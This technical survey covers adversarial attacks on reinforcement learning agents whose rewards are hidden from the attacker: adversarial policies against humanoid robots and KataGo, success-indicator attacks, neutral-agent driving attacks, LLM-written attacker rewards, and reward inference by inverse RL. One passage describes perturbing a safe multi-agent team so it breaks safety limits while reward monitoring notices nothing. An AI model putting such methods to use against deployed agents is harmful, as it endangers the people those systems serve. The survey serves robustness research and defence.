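# Attacking reinforcement learning agents whose objectives are unknown

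## An attacker who cannot see the victim's reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, its reward, and training adjusts its behaviour to maximise the total reward. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents act in the same environment, like cars on a road or trading programs on an exchange. Each agent's actions change what the others see and the rewards they receive, which makes attacks possible. An attacker, which may be one of the agents or an outsider who tampers with the environment, tries to make another agent, the victim, fail or behave as the attacker wants.

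The most direct way to build such an attacker is to train it on the negative of the victim's reward. That requires knowing the reward, which a real attacker often would not. How much an attacker can do without it also matters to defenders, because if it could do very little, an owner could protect an agent just by keeping its reward secret.

### States, policies and returns

At each time step $t$, the environment is in a state $s_t$, which describes everything that affects what happens next, such as the position and remaining charge of each robot in a warehouse. The agent picks an action $a_t$, and the environment moves to a new state, perhaps with some randomness. The agent then receives a reward $r_t$. The reward function, or objective, determines these rewards. The agent's policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ of each action in each state. With a single agent, this model is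 a Markov decision process, or MDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

An agent that looked only at its next reward would never give up a small gain now for a large one later. Training therefore aims at the discounted return,

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 two steps away counts as 8.1. Because both the environment and the policy may involve chance, what matters is the average, or expected, return. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return of an agent that starts in state $s$ and follows $\pi$. The action-value function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent first takes action $a$ and follows $\pi$ from then on. An attacker that could read these functions would have a map of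 the states in which the victim does badly.

Adding a second player turns the MDP into a two-player Markov game. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) pitted simulated robots against one another in such games. In its notation, $\alpha$ marks the attacker and $\nu$ the victim. The game consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions for each player ($A_\alpha$ and $A_\nu$), a transition function $T$ that gives the probability of each next state, and two reward functions, $R_\alpha$ and $R_\nu$. The next state and both rewards depend on what both players do. The game is zero-sum if $R_\alpha = -R_\nu$, meaning that one player's gain is always the other's loss.

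### What makes an attack strategic

A pedestrian who stumbles into the road interferes with a self-driving car but does not attack it. An attack is strategic when the attacker plans over many steps and anticipates how the victim will respond. The attacker may do no harm for several steps in order to lead the victim into a worse situation. Early attacks on reinforcement learning mostly did not plan ahead. According to *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023), they borrowed methods for fooling image classifiers and aimed for large immediate damage, while later attacks began to consider later effects.

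Planning against another agent sounds harder than planning in a passive environment, but if the victim's policy is fixed, the two problems have the same form. Fixed policies are common: in safety-critical systems, developers usually validate a model and then freeze it. From the attacker's side such a victim is just another part of the environment. The attacker acts, the victim's policy produces a response, and a new state follows:

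$$T_\alpha(s, a^\alpha) = T(s, a^\alpha, a^\nu), \qquad a^\nu \sim \pi_\nu(\cdot \mid s).$$

This is an ordinary MDP, and the attacker can solve it with standard reinforcement learning, provided it has something to maximise. McMahan and colleagues proved a similar result for outside attackers who tamper with the signals passing between the victim and its environment. Their attacker also faces an MDP, whose size grows only polynomially with the size of the original problem, so it can compute an optimal attack efficiently if it knows the environment and the victim's policy.

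Strategic interference can be far more effective than random interference. In one game that Gleave and colleagues used, a humanoid runner must reach a finish line and a second humanoid must stop it. An opponent trained specifically against that runner won 86% of the episodes, although it never stood up. Opponents that moved at random or lay limp each won less than 1%, both in this game and in sumo matches. In a penalty shootout, however, they won between 30% and 50% of the time, which suggests that some victims lose easily to almost any unfamiliar behavior.

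### Why the reward may be out of reach

The simplest reason an attacker cannot see the victim's reward is that the reward function is not needed after training. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy*, point out that a deployed agent runs only its policy network. The rewards and the value function are used in training, and an attacker has no obvious way to access either after deployment. Guessing the reward from the task is unreliable because developers add shaping terms, which are extra rewards for intermediate progress that speed up learning. An outsider may know that a walking robot is supposed to reach the far wall but not how its training rewarded posture or penalised wasted energy.

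The victim also often belongs to someone else. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Peng, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) observes that in systems where many parties run their own agents, victims' rewards are "often private" and the games are usually not zero-sum, so the attacker cannot infer the victim's losses from its own gains. Its example of a motive is a company that wants a rival brand's self-driving cars to crash. *Reward-Free Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Fujimoto, Doster and colleagues, 2021) defines the game as the extreme case, in which the victim has a reward function and the attacker has none. Its workshop abstract gives autonomous vehicles and delivery drones as victims whose precise goals an attacker might not know.

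Some owners would go further and hide the reward deliberately. *How Private Is Your RL Policy?* (2021) says that reward functions are often sensitive because developers build them on people's private information. *Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception* (2024) treats the reward as a record of its owner's preferences and gives law enforcement as an example where secrecy serves security. In *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021) designed agents whose behaviour is meant to leave an observer unsure of the reward. Withholding the function alone would not be enough, because an attacker can usually watch the agent's behaviour, which carries information about the reward.

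People who test agents for robustness can run into the same limit, although a developer testing its own system has full access to it. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) uses a team of agents' own value estimates to search for starting positions from which the team will fail. A run counts as a failure if its total reward falls below a threshold, such as two standard deviations below the team's average. An outside tester without the reward could not apply that definition, let alone the search method.

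Outside testers of AI systems in general also tend not to see the reward. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) describes auditors who see only a system's outputs for given inputs, and argues that they also need contextual material such as documentation, code and training details. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that evaluators of leading AI companies' models rarely, if ever, receive even basic training documentation. The reward function is the kind of training detail that both works describe as missing, though neither is about Markov games.

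### What the attacker sees and what it can change

An attacker's knowledge is separate from its powers. It may see any combination of the states, the victim's actions, the victim's rewards, and the weights of the victim's neural network. *The Faults in Our Pi Stars* (2018), an early overview of security problems in the field, listed the reward function separately from the victim's model, parameters and learning algorithm.

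McMahan and colleagues distinguish four ways an outsider can intervene in each time step. It can change the state of the environment, the observation that reaches the victim, the action the victim sends back, or the reward the victim receives. An attacker that is itself a player may have none of these powers and only choose its own actions. For example, a malicious driver can brake suddenly in front of a self-driving car but cannot alter its camera images. When such an attacker succeeds by training against one particular victim, its policy is called an adversarial policy.

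An attacker may know a lot but have little power to interfere, or the reverse. The passive attackers in *The Faults in Our Pi Stars* only watch the victim to learn about its model. The attacker in *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2025) can add small errors to the agents' observations but cannot read those observations or anything else.

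The usual labels, "white-box" for an attacker with full access to the victim's internals and "black-box" for one without, don't reliably indicate whether an attack needs the victim's reward. Gleave and colleagues call the victim a black box because the attacker cannot see its weights, but their attacker knows who won each game, which in a zero-sum game reveals much about the victim's reward. The black-box attacker in *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cannot see the victim's internals either, but it can train a substitute agent in the clean environment, which requires some kind of reward signal. Zheng and colleagues use the term more strictly, for an attacker that also lacks the victim's training rewards, and they criticize an earlier attack, SA-RL, for being presented as black-box while relying on those rewards.

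Published attacks usually assume access to the victim's reward. Andam and colleagues tabulated the assumptions of eight earlier attacks on cooperative agents. All eight assume access to the rewards, though three do not need the victim's policy and two do not need the training environment. The sample is small, and Andam and colleagues chose it for comparison with their own method, which needs no rewards. But broad access is still a common assumption. Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe white-box attackers as "widely adopted" and defend the choice by arguing that a strong attacker exposes weaknesses that a weak one would miss. That is a good reason to assume a strong attacker when auditing one's own system for the worst case, but such an audit reveals little about what an actual rival could do. For that question, Andam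 and colleagues are right that weaker assumptions apply to more situations, even if the resulting attacks usually do less damage.

### Three aims

The attacker's goal determines what it needs to know. McMahan and colleagues express every goal in the same form. The attacker has a score $g(s,a,r)$, which can depend on the state, the victim's action and the victim's reward, and it looks for the attack that maximizes the expected discounted sum of these scores. Different choices of $g$ give different attackers, and three choices cover most of the literature.

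A harm-seeking attacker wants the victim's return to be as low as possible, so $g = -r$. In the notation of the Markov game, it solves

$$\min_{\pi_\alpha} \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R_\nu(s_t, a^\alpha_t, a^\nu_t)\Big].$$

A self-interested attacker has a payoff of its own and maximises that, whatever this does to the victim:

$$\max_{\pi_\alpha} \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R_\alpha(s_t, a^\alpha_t, a^\nu_t)\Big].$$

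A target-behaviour attacker has in mind a policy $\pi^\dagger$ for the victim and wants the victim's actions to match it as often as possible:

$$\max_{\pi_\alpha} \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \, \mathbf{1}\{a^\nu_t = \pi^\dagger(s_t)\}\Big].$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the statement in the braces is true and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts matches, discounting later ones. In all three formulas, $\pi_\alpha$ is the attacker's policy, whether the attacker acts as a player or tampers from outside.

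The victim's reward function $R_\nu$ appears only in the harm-seeking formula. A harm-seeking attacker that doesn't know $R_\nu$ cannot tell which of two attacks did more harm, even after running both and observing everything the victim did. The other two attackers can measure their success without $R_\nu$. A self-interested attacker knows its own reward, and a target-behaviour attacker can compare the victim's actions with its own list of target actions. For example, the target-behaviour attack U2 in *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) alters learning agents' rewards to push them towards a policy the attacker chose, even though it starts with no knowledge of the environment or the agents' learning algorithms.

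This is a claim about definitions. Knowing $R_\nu$ may still help the other attackers predict how the victim will respond, especially if the victim keeps learning and will adapt. Some aims also mix the types. Zhu and colleagues want a team of agents to violate its safety constraints, which is a score the attacker chooses, but they also require that the team's reward barely fall, so that nobody monitoring the reward notices. That condition makes the attacker's aim depend partly on the victim's reward.

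### Same behaviour, different weak point

A harm-seeking attacker can know what the victim does in every state and still not know what to disrupt. A small example shows why.

A delivery robot can reach its destination through corridor 1 or corridor 2, and it always takes the best open route. Under goal X, corridor 1 is worth 10 to the robot and corridor 2 is worth 9. Under goal Y, corridor 1 is worth 10 and corridor 2 is worth 0. The attacker knows that the goal is either X or Y but not which. With its one move, the attacker can block corridor 1, which forces the robot into corridor 2, or block the charging point, which reduces the robot's reward by 5 under either goal.

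| | Goal X | Goal Y |
|---|---|---|
| What the robot does if left alone | takes corridor 1 | takes corridor 1 |
| Loss if the attacker blocks corridor 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Loss if the attacker blocks the charging point | 5 | 5 |

The undisturbed robot behaves identically under goals X and Y, but the attacker should block the charging point if the goal is X and corridor 1 if it is Y. Under goal X, closing corridor 1 would only send the robot along a route that is nearly as good.

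Watching more trips doesn't help the attacker either, because the robot takes corridor 1 every time under both goals. If the attacker initially gives goal Y a probability of $p$, that probability never changes. Blocking corridor 1 does $1 \cdot (1-p) + 10p = 1 + 9p$ damage on average, which is more than 5 only if $p$ is above 4/9. An attacker that starts at $p = 1/2$ will therefore block corridor 1 and expect to do 5.5 damage. If it could learn the goal before choosing, it would expect to do 7.5, the average of 5 under X and 10 under Y.

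The numbers in this example were chosen to make the robot's goal matter to the attacker. If corridor 2 were worth 4 under goal X, blocking corridor 1 would be the better attack under both goals, and the attacker would not need to know which goal the robot had. The robot is also unusually consistent. If it occasionally took a slightly worse route, it would sometimes use corridor 2 under goal X but almost never under goal Y, so an attacker who watched long enough could tell which goal it had. How often real victims resemble this robot is an empirical question.

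The ambiguity matters only to an attacker who wants to do harm. A competitor who wants corridor 1 for itself will block it whichever goal the robot has, and so will an attacker who wants the robot in corridor 2.

Published work describes three ways for an attacker to deal with the missing reward. The attacker can use the reward anyway if some source supplies it, or replace it with another objective, such as whether the victim completed its task. The attacker can also infer the reward from a record of the victim's behaviour or from its reactions to probes. Finally, the attacker can do without the reward and work from behaviour alone, for example by copying the victim's policy or making its choices as uncertain as possible.

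## Attacks that use the victim's reward or a stand-in for it

In many games, the victim's objective is easy to infer. Anyone who knows the rules of Go can tell who won, and a program built to play Go was presumably trained to win. If the game is also zero-sum, the attacker can train on its own results and doesn't need the victim's reward function, even if that function includes shaping terms.

An owner auditing for the worst case has reason to assume that the attacker knows the agent's objective, even if it is secret, because secrets leak. Cryptographers have reasoned this way since the 1880s, when Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. But a failed attack by a well-informed attacker is only weak evidence that the agent is secure, because the attacker may have searched badly. Some of the attacks below succeed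 where earlier ones with the same information, or more, failed.

### Training against a fixed victim

To train an adversarial policy, the attacker needs a victim whose policy stays fixed and the chance to play against it many times. Training then runs in a loop:

1. The attacker plays a batch of episodes against the victim, using its current policy, which starts out more or less random.
2. It scores each step. An attacker with the victim's reward function uses $-R_\nu$ at every step. An attacker that knows only the result gives itself, say, 1 for a win and −1 for a loss at the end of the episode, and nothing before that.
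3. For each action it took, it estimates the advantage $\hat A$, which is how much better things went afterwards than they usually go from that state.
4. It makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative advantage less likely.
5. It plays a new batch with the changed policy.

A common choice for step 4 is proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that keeps each change small. If $\rho$ is an action's new probability divided by its old one, PPO maximises

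$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(\rho \hat A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A\big)\big].$$

The clip function keeps $\rho$ between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, raising the probability of a successful action from 0.10 improves the objective only until the probability reaches 0.12. Large steps would be risky because the batch only contains the victim's responses to the old policy.

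The score used in step 2 affects how fast the attacker learns. In the game with the humanoid runner, an episode lasts up to 500 steps. An attacker that scores only the result gets a single number for all its actions in the episode.

### From humanoid robots to Go

Gleave and colleagues trained their attackers this way in zero-sum games, against victims that another group had trained and released. The victims had trained in pairs for 680 to 1,360 million time steps, each against randomly chosen older versions of its opponent. Such self-play prepares an agent for opponents that are learning to play well, but it apparently does little to prepare the agent for an opponent that lies on the ground.

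Later groups could not match the 86% success rate that Gleave and colleagues reported against the runner. With the same method, Zheng and colleagues reached 59.64%, and Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, reached 51%. In the penalty shootout, Jiang's group did better than Zheng's, with 68% against 47.02%. These differences don't cast doubt on the weakness itself, because training runs vary a lot and the victims may have differed. But a comparison between two attacks is of little use unless the same group ran both.

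Victims more skilled than simulated humanoids can have such weaknesses too. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes attacks on KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human. The most effective attacker exploited KataGo's misjudgement of groups of stones that form a ring. Searching further ahead normally makes a Go program stronger, but the attack could still win when KataGo used up to 10 million search steps, or "visits", per move. One of the researchers, a Go expert, then learned the attack and beat a range of superhuman programs without a computer's help. The attacker therefore needs a score only while looking for the weakness.

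KataGo's developers responded with adversarial training, adding positions from the attacks to the program's training data. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested the retrained program by training an earlier attacker further. The resulting attacker used a larger, oblong ring and won 56% of its games against the retrained KataGo at 65,536 visits per move. The original attack had won more often against the undefended program, so the defence reduced the weakness but did not remove it.

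*Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022) reports more encouraging results from other two-player games, where retrained victims became much more resistant to attackers produced by several algorithms. The Go experiments suggest a stricter test, in which the attacker is trained again after the victim is retrained.

### Working from the victim's value estimates

Many trained agents have a critic, a network that estimates the value function, which is the future reward the agent can expect. An attacker that can read the critic therefore needs the reward function less. Fujimoto and colleagues, for example, include an attacker that minimises the victim's value.

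*CIVA* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a critic to attack DreamerV3, an agent that acts on images and keeps an internal summary of what it has seen. The attacker changes each image by at most 24 out of 255 brightness levels, in the direction that most lowers the critic's estimate. Most such changes, collected offline beforehand, lay along a few directions, so during the attack the attacker searches only 32 directions instead of all 12,288 pixel values. On a simulated walking task, the attack reduced the victim's reward by 26% from its normal 952. Adding the same pattern to every image reduced it by 23%.

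Lowering the critic's estimate does not by itself lower the reward, because a separate part of the network chooses the actions in DreamerV3. The attack presumably works because both parts read the same internal summary, so a change that lowers the estimate also tends to disturb the choice of action. The attacker needs full access to the victim's networks.

### Success or failure as the only score

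Zheng and colleagues do without both the reward function and the critic. Their method, IMAP, replaces the reward with an indicator $\hat r$ that equals 1 if the victim completes its task and 0 otherwise. The attacker maximises

$$J = -\mathbb{E}[\hat r] + \tau J_I.$$

The first term is minus the victim's probability of success. Alone, it gives an attacker early in training little to learn from. If the victim succeeds in every episode, all the attacker's attempts get the same score, even if some nearly worked. The second term is therefore an exploration bonus, $J_I$, weighted by $\tau$.

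Zheng and colleagues tried four bonuses, which reward the attacker for spreading its visits evenly over the possible states, reaching states that its earlier policies rarely reached, drawing the victim towards a chosen bad state, or behaving differently from its past policies. The default bad state is the victim's starting position, since a victim that stays there has achieved nothing. Too much exploration can distract the attacker from its goal, so an optional rule reduces $\tau$ when the attacker's results get worse from one round of training to the next.

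With the bonus for rarely visited states, IMAP stopped the runner in 83.91% of episodes, compared with 59.64% for the method of Gleave and colleagues. The blocker learned to intercept the runner instead of collapsing. In the penalty shootout, IMAP won 56.96% of episodes, compared with 47.02% for the earlier method. Both methods used only the win or loss as a training signal, so the improvement came from better exploration. It also depended on exploring the victim's states, since the success rate dropped back to about 60% when the bonus covered only the attacker's own states.

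The method also works for an attacker that adds small errors to the observations of a single robot. In one walking task, the victim scored 0.95 without an attack. The older attack SA-RL, using the same success indicator, reduced this only to 0.85, while IMAP with the bad-state bonus reduced it to −0.04. In four running tasks, Zheng and colleagues measured the damage by the victim's episode reward, though the attacker had access only to the indicator. Both attacks reduced the reward of an undefended robot called HalfCheetah from 7,117 to 0. When finishing the task and earning reward go together this closely, the indicator is enough to do serious harm. But Zheng and colleagues gave every attacker the indicator, so their results don't show how much more harm an attacker could do with the true reward.

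To use the indicator, the attacker still has to know something about the task, such as where the finish line is and how long the runner has to reach it, or which spot in a maze the robot is heading for. The indicator also doesn't measure any harm short of failure. The delivery robot from the previous section could presumably still make its delivery after the attacker blocked its charging point. An attacker relying on the indicator would count that as no harm, although the robot lost 5.

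### Scoring failure by rules

Peng and colleagues use a more detailed score. Their attackers are neutral agents, such as cars that share a road with the victims but neither compete nor cooperate with them. The method starts from a list of "failure paths", or ways in which the victims' task can go wrong. For a self-driving car, these include having a collision, running out of time and driving against the traffic. Each path has its own score $R_j$, and the attacker adds the scores up with weights that a person sets by hand:

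$$R_\alpha = w_1 R_1 + w_2 R_2 + \dots + w_n R_n.$$

For example, $R_1$ might measure damage to the victims and $R_2$ how far they have fallen behind.

Computing these scores at every step would require a full view of the scene, and a neutral car sees only its surroundings. Peng and colleagues therefore train a neural network with a memory of earlier inputs to estimate the score from what the attackers can see. At the end of each episode, the attackers find out how the victims fared. The total score $R$ is 0 if the victims completed their mission and a large positive number if they failed. The network's estimates $\hat r_t$ for the individual steps should add up to this total, so training minimises

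$$\Big(R - \sum_t \hat r_t\Big)^2.$$

Many ways of dividing the total would fit a single episode equally well, so the network can learn which situations tend to precede failure only by comparing many episodes.

On four maps of the strategy game StarCraft II, the attack cut the victims' win rates from at least 95% to 10% or less. In driving simulations, it cut the victims' success rate from 100% to 12% on a highway and from 72% to 28% at an intersection. The StarCraft victims had already encountered unpredictable bystanders in training, where third-party units moved at random.

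The attackers did better with this score than with a traditional one, which Peng and colleagues describe as the negative of the victims' reward, so knowing that reward doesn't guarantee a good training signal. On two StarCraft maps, they report that this score lowered the win rate by an average of 80%, while the traditional score lowered it by 20% on one and 15% on the other. On a harder map, both scores achieved 90%. They explain the difference by saying that an untrained attacker facing a competent team gets almost only negative rewards at first, which makes it hard to learn.

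In one experiment, retraining the victims against the neutral agents raised their win rate under attack from 0 to 80% but lowered their win rate without an attack from 95% to 35%. PATROL, a defence designed for two-player games, did much better on a map with one victim, which won 82% of the time under attack and 98% otherwise. But when the number of attackers changed and they trained again, the victim's win rate fell to 38%.

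These attackers never see the victims' reward, but they need to know a lot about the task. They must be told the mission, which outcomes count as failure and how much each one matters, and they must be able to see the victims' condition at the end. A car company attacking a rival's cars would already know most of this. Defining failure would be much harder for a trading program that might be trying to make a profit or to hedge against losses elsewhere.

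Peng and colleagues also raise a doubt about another kind of attack, in which the attacker controls one member of a cooperative team. In their experiments, making one member act at random could severely increase the team's failure rate, though they give no figures. A team attacked this way may therefore fail only because it has lost a useful member. To show that the attacker's strategy matters, an experiment needs to compare the attacker with a randomly acting teammate, much as Gleave and colleagues compared their trained opponents with random ones.

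### A language model writes the attacker's reward

Jiang and colleagues use a large language model, GPT-4o, to write the attacker's reward. Given a description of the environment, its variables and the objectives of the task, GPT-4o proposes four reward functions, and the attacker trains briefly on each. GPT-4o then uses the training records to pick the best one, which becomes the starting point for four new proposals, and four rounds of this were enough.

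The final reward for sumo wrestling is far more detailed than a win or a loss. The attacker earns points for staying upright, controlling the ring and unbalancing its opponent, and loses points for wasting energy. Stability counts for more early in training, and the weight shifts towards aggression as the attacker's win rate improves.

In all six environments that Jiang and colleagues tried, attackers trained on these rewards did better than attackers with fixed scores. They stopped the runner in 80% of episodes, compared with 51% for attackers using a simple win-or-loss score and 74% for those using a score that combines the attacker's gain with the victim's loss. When the victim was a car merging onto a highway, the rates were 53%, 33% and 38%, respectively.

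A further stage identifies critical states, in which a random action by the victim would do the most damage, and gives the attacker extra reward for influencing the victim there. This added 3 to 7 percentage points. The search for critical states minimises the victim's expected return while replacing some of its actions with random ones, which seems to require a measure of the victim's reward and the power to override its actions. However, Jiang and colleagues say that their attacker cannot override the victim's actions and influences it only by playing.

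Even without that stage, the method doesn't discover the victim's objective, because the prompt already contains the objectives of the task. The language model also supplies background knowledge, such as the fact that a sumo wrestler who is off balance is close to losing. The method saves the work of turning this knowledge into a detailed score.

### When the known reward misleads

Even an attacker that knows the victim's reward exactly may be wrong to negate it. In a general-sum game, one side's loss need not be the other's gain, so the negated reward is the right goal only for a harm-seeking attacker. Suppose a self-interested driver can either cause a collision with the victim or block its lane:

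| Attacker's move | Victim's payoff | Attacker's payoff | Negated victim payoff | Attacker's payoff minus victim's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause a collision | −10 | −4 | 10 | 6 |
| Block the lane | −3 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

An attacker trained on the negated payoff would cause the collision and damage its own car, even though blocking the lane would maximise its own payoff.

*Imitating Opponent to Win* credits Guo and colleagues with extending adversarial policies to general-sum games. According to Peng and colleagues, Guo's group scores the attacker by its own gain minus the victim's reward. In a zero-sum game this score is twice the attacker's gain, so maximising it leads to the same behaviour as maximising the gain alone. In the driving example it still favours the collision over blocking the lane, by 6 to 5, because it weights harm to the victim equally with the attacker's own gain. If harm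 instead has a weight of $w$, the collision scores $-4 + 10w$ and blocking the lane scores $2 + 3w$, so the attacker prefers the collision only if $w$ is above 6/7. The right value of $w$ depends on what the attacker wants, so it cannot be determined from the victim's reward function.

The reward may also leave out something the victim's owner cares about. In safe multi-agent reinforcement learning, a team of agents learns to maximise its reward while keeping a separate safety cost below a limit. Zhu and colleagues attacked such teams by adding small errors to some agents' observations, using full access to the team's policies and critics. One version of the attack, MinMax-R, searches for actions with high estimated reward, according to the team's critic, while allowing for small counteracting moves by the other agents. It then finds observation errors that steer the compromised agents towards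 those actions.

The table below gives the results for four training algorithms on a simulated hand-manipulation task, with three of the six agents compromised.

| Victims' training algorithm | Reward without attack | Reward under MinMax-R | Safety cost without attack | Safety cost under MinMax-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACPO | 526.3 | 567.2 | 66.1 | 122.5 |
| MAPPO-Lag | 618.7 | 653.1 | 0.0 | 12.9 |
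| WCMASAC | 632.9 | 660.5 | 7.2 | 23.6 |
| HASAC-Lag | 542.7 | 586.4 | 26.9 | 50.1 |

Both the average reward and the average safety cost rose in every case. The changes in reward were small compared with the spread of the results (the standard deviation for MACPO under attack was 57.6), but the reward clearly did not collapse. This is probably because the teams had learned to give up some reward for safety, and the attack pushed them to recover it. An attack meant to lower the reward would have pushed the teams in a different direction and been easier to notice.

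How much the reward critic helped the attacker depended on the victim. Random errors of the same size raised MACPO's safety cost even more, to 128.8, but also lowered its reward to 497.4, so the critic mainly made the attack on that team harder to detect. Random errors caused MAPPO-Lag no safety cost, so the attacker needed the critic to do damage there.

Zhu and colleagues also tested a version that uses the critic for the safety cost. On the hand task, with three agents compromised, this version did more damage than MinMax-R to three of the four teams. But on a simulated running task, MinMax-R caused the highest safety cost for all four teams.

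## Inferring the reward from recorded behaviour

The attackers in the previous section had to be told what counts as failure. An attacker without that knowledge may still have a recording of the victim's behaviour, and can look for a reward function that would explain it. This is inverse reinforcement learning, the reverse of ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts from a reward and produces a policy. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the question back to the control theorist Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether one could recover a controller's costs from its optimal behaviour.

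An attacker could instead copy the victim's policy, and a good copy is enough to predict every response if the victim never changes. But the copy goes out of date if the victim keeps learning, and it doesn't give an attacker the score it needs to measure harm to the victim. Cao and colleagues add that an observer needs the true reward, not just any reward that fits the recorded behaviour, to predict behaviour in a changed environment. This applies to attacks because they change the victim's environment.

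### From choices to reward differences

Most current methods assume that the agent usually takes the better action but sometimes takes a worse one. In the maximum-entropy model, the probability of an action grows exponentially with its value:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(Q(s,a)/\lambda)}{\sum_{a'} \exp(Q(s,a')/\lambda)}.$$

The temperature $\lambda$ sets how random the agent is. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the probability that the agent takes the best action approaches one. The model is exactly right for an agent that maximises its reward plus $\lambda$ times the entropy of its policy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the actions. Some training algorithms include this entropy term to encourage exploration. For other agents, the model roughly describes occasional mistakes.

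Suppose an agent makes a single choice and goes left 80% of the time and right 20% of the time. The ratio of the two probabilities is 4, so the model gives

$$R(\text{left}) - R(\text{right}) = \lambda \ln 4.$$

The difference in reward is 1.39 if the temperature is 1 and 2.77 if it is 2. The choices don't determine the absolute level of the rewards, since rewards of 1.39 and 0 produce the same choices as rewards of 101.39 and 100.

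When choices have later consequences, $Q$ also contains future rewards, and the observer has to search for a reward function that fits:

1. It guesses a reward function $R_\theta$ with adjustable parameters $\theta$.
2. It works out how an agent with that reward would behave, which gives a policy $\pi_\theta$. For this it needs the discount factor and the transition probabilities, which it can estimate by counting what followed each action.
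3. It computes the log-likelihood of the recorded states and actions, $\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$.
4. It changes $\theta$ to raise the likelihood and returns to step 2.

Short records make the estimate imprecise. If the 80% came from 100 choices, its standard error is 4 percentage points, and at temperature 1 the estimated difference could easily be from 1.15 to 1.66. Rare actions are a worse problem. An action that the agent takes once in 1,000 times is 6.9 worse than the alternative, and one taken once in 100,000 times is 11.5 worse, but a record of a few hundred choices will probably contain neither. A harm-seeking attacker therefore has the least data on the actions it cares about most, which are those the victim avoids.

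The delivery robot from the first section always took the best route, so the attacker learned nothing from watching it. If the robot instead follows the maximum-entropy model with a temperature of 1, it uses corridor 2 on 27% of its trips under goal X and about once in 22,000 trips under goal Y. Ten trips in a row through corridor 1 would then have a 4% probability under goal X, and an attacker that initially considered the two goals equally likely would now assign 96% probability to goal Y. At a temperature of 0.1, the robot would use corridor 2 about once in 22,000 trips even under goal X, and the attacker would again learn almost nothing from ten trips. The attacker learns from the robot's mistakes, so the goal of a well-trained and consistent victim is harder to infer.

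### Many rewards for one policy

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the reward functions under which a given policy is optimal. If the reward depends only on the state, the condition is that in every state the policy's action leads, on average, to states at least as valuable as those any other action leads to:

$$\sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, \pi(s))\, V^\pi(s') \;\ge\; \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a)\, V^\pi(s') \quad \text{for all } s, a.$$

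Oh's lecture *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* starts from the definition of an optimal policy and derives the inequality that a reward must satisfy for the victim's behaviour to be optimal. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies it, because every value is then zero and the two sides are equal, so any behaviour is optimal, including the victim's.

To avoid such empty answers, Ng and Russell pick the reward that most clearly separates the observed policy from the alternatives. This tie-break is reasonable for imitating the agent, but it can mislead an attacker. For the consistent delivery robot, it would favour goal Y, which makes corridor 1 better by 10, over goal X, which makes it better by 1. The attacker would then block corridor 1. If the goal were really X, this would do 1 unit of damage when the attacker could have done 5.

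An agent that follows the maximum-entropy model gives away more, because the observer can see how strongly it prefers each action as well as which one it prefers. The reward is still ambiguous. In this model, $\lambda \log \pi(a \mid s)$ equals $Q(s,a) - V(s)$, and $Q(s,a)$ is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Rearranging gives

$$R(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s').$$

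The observer can estimate the first term but cannot observe $V$. Cao and colleagues proved that any function of the state can replace $V$, and that each one yields exactly one reward function that reproduces the policy. With 100 states and 4 actions, there are 400 unknown rewards. The probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the policy supplies 300 independent numbers and leaves 100 free. The observer cannot tell whether the agent took an action for its immediate reward or for the states it leads to.

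### Which ambiguities hurt an attacker

An attacker does not need the true reward as long as its estimate ranks the possible attacks correctly. One well-known ambiguity is harmless by this standard. Potential-based shaping adds $\gamma \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$ to the reward for each transition, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state. Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that this leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every environment, so behaviour cannot reveal whether a developer used it. Over a whole run the added terms cancel in pairs:

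$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big[\gamma \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = -\Phi(s_0).$$

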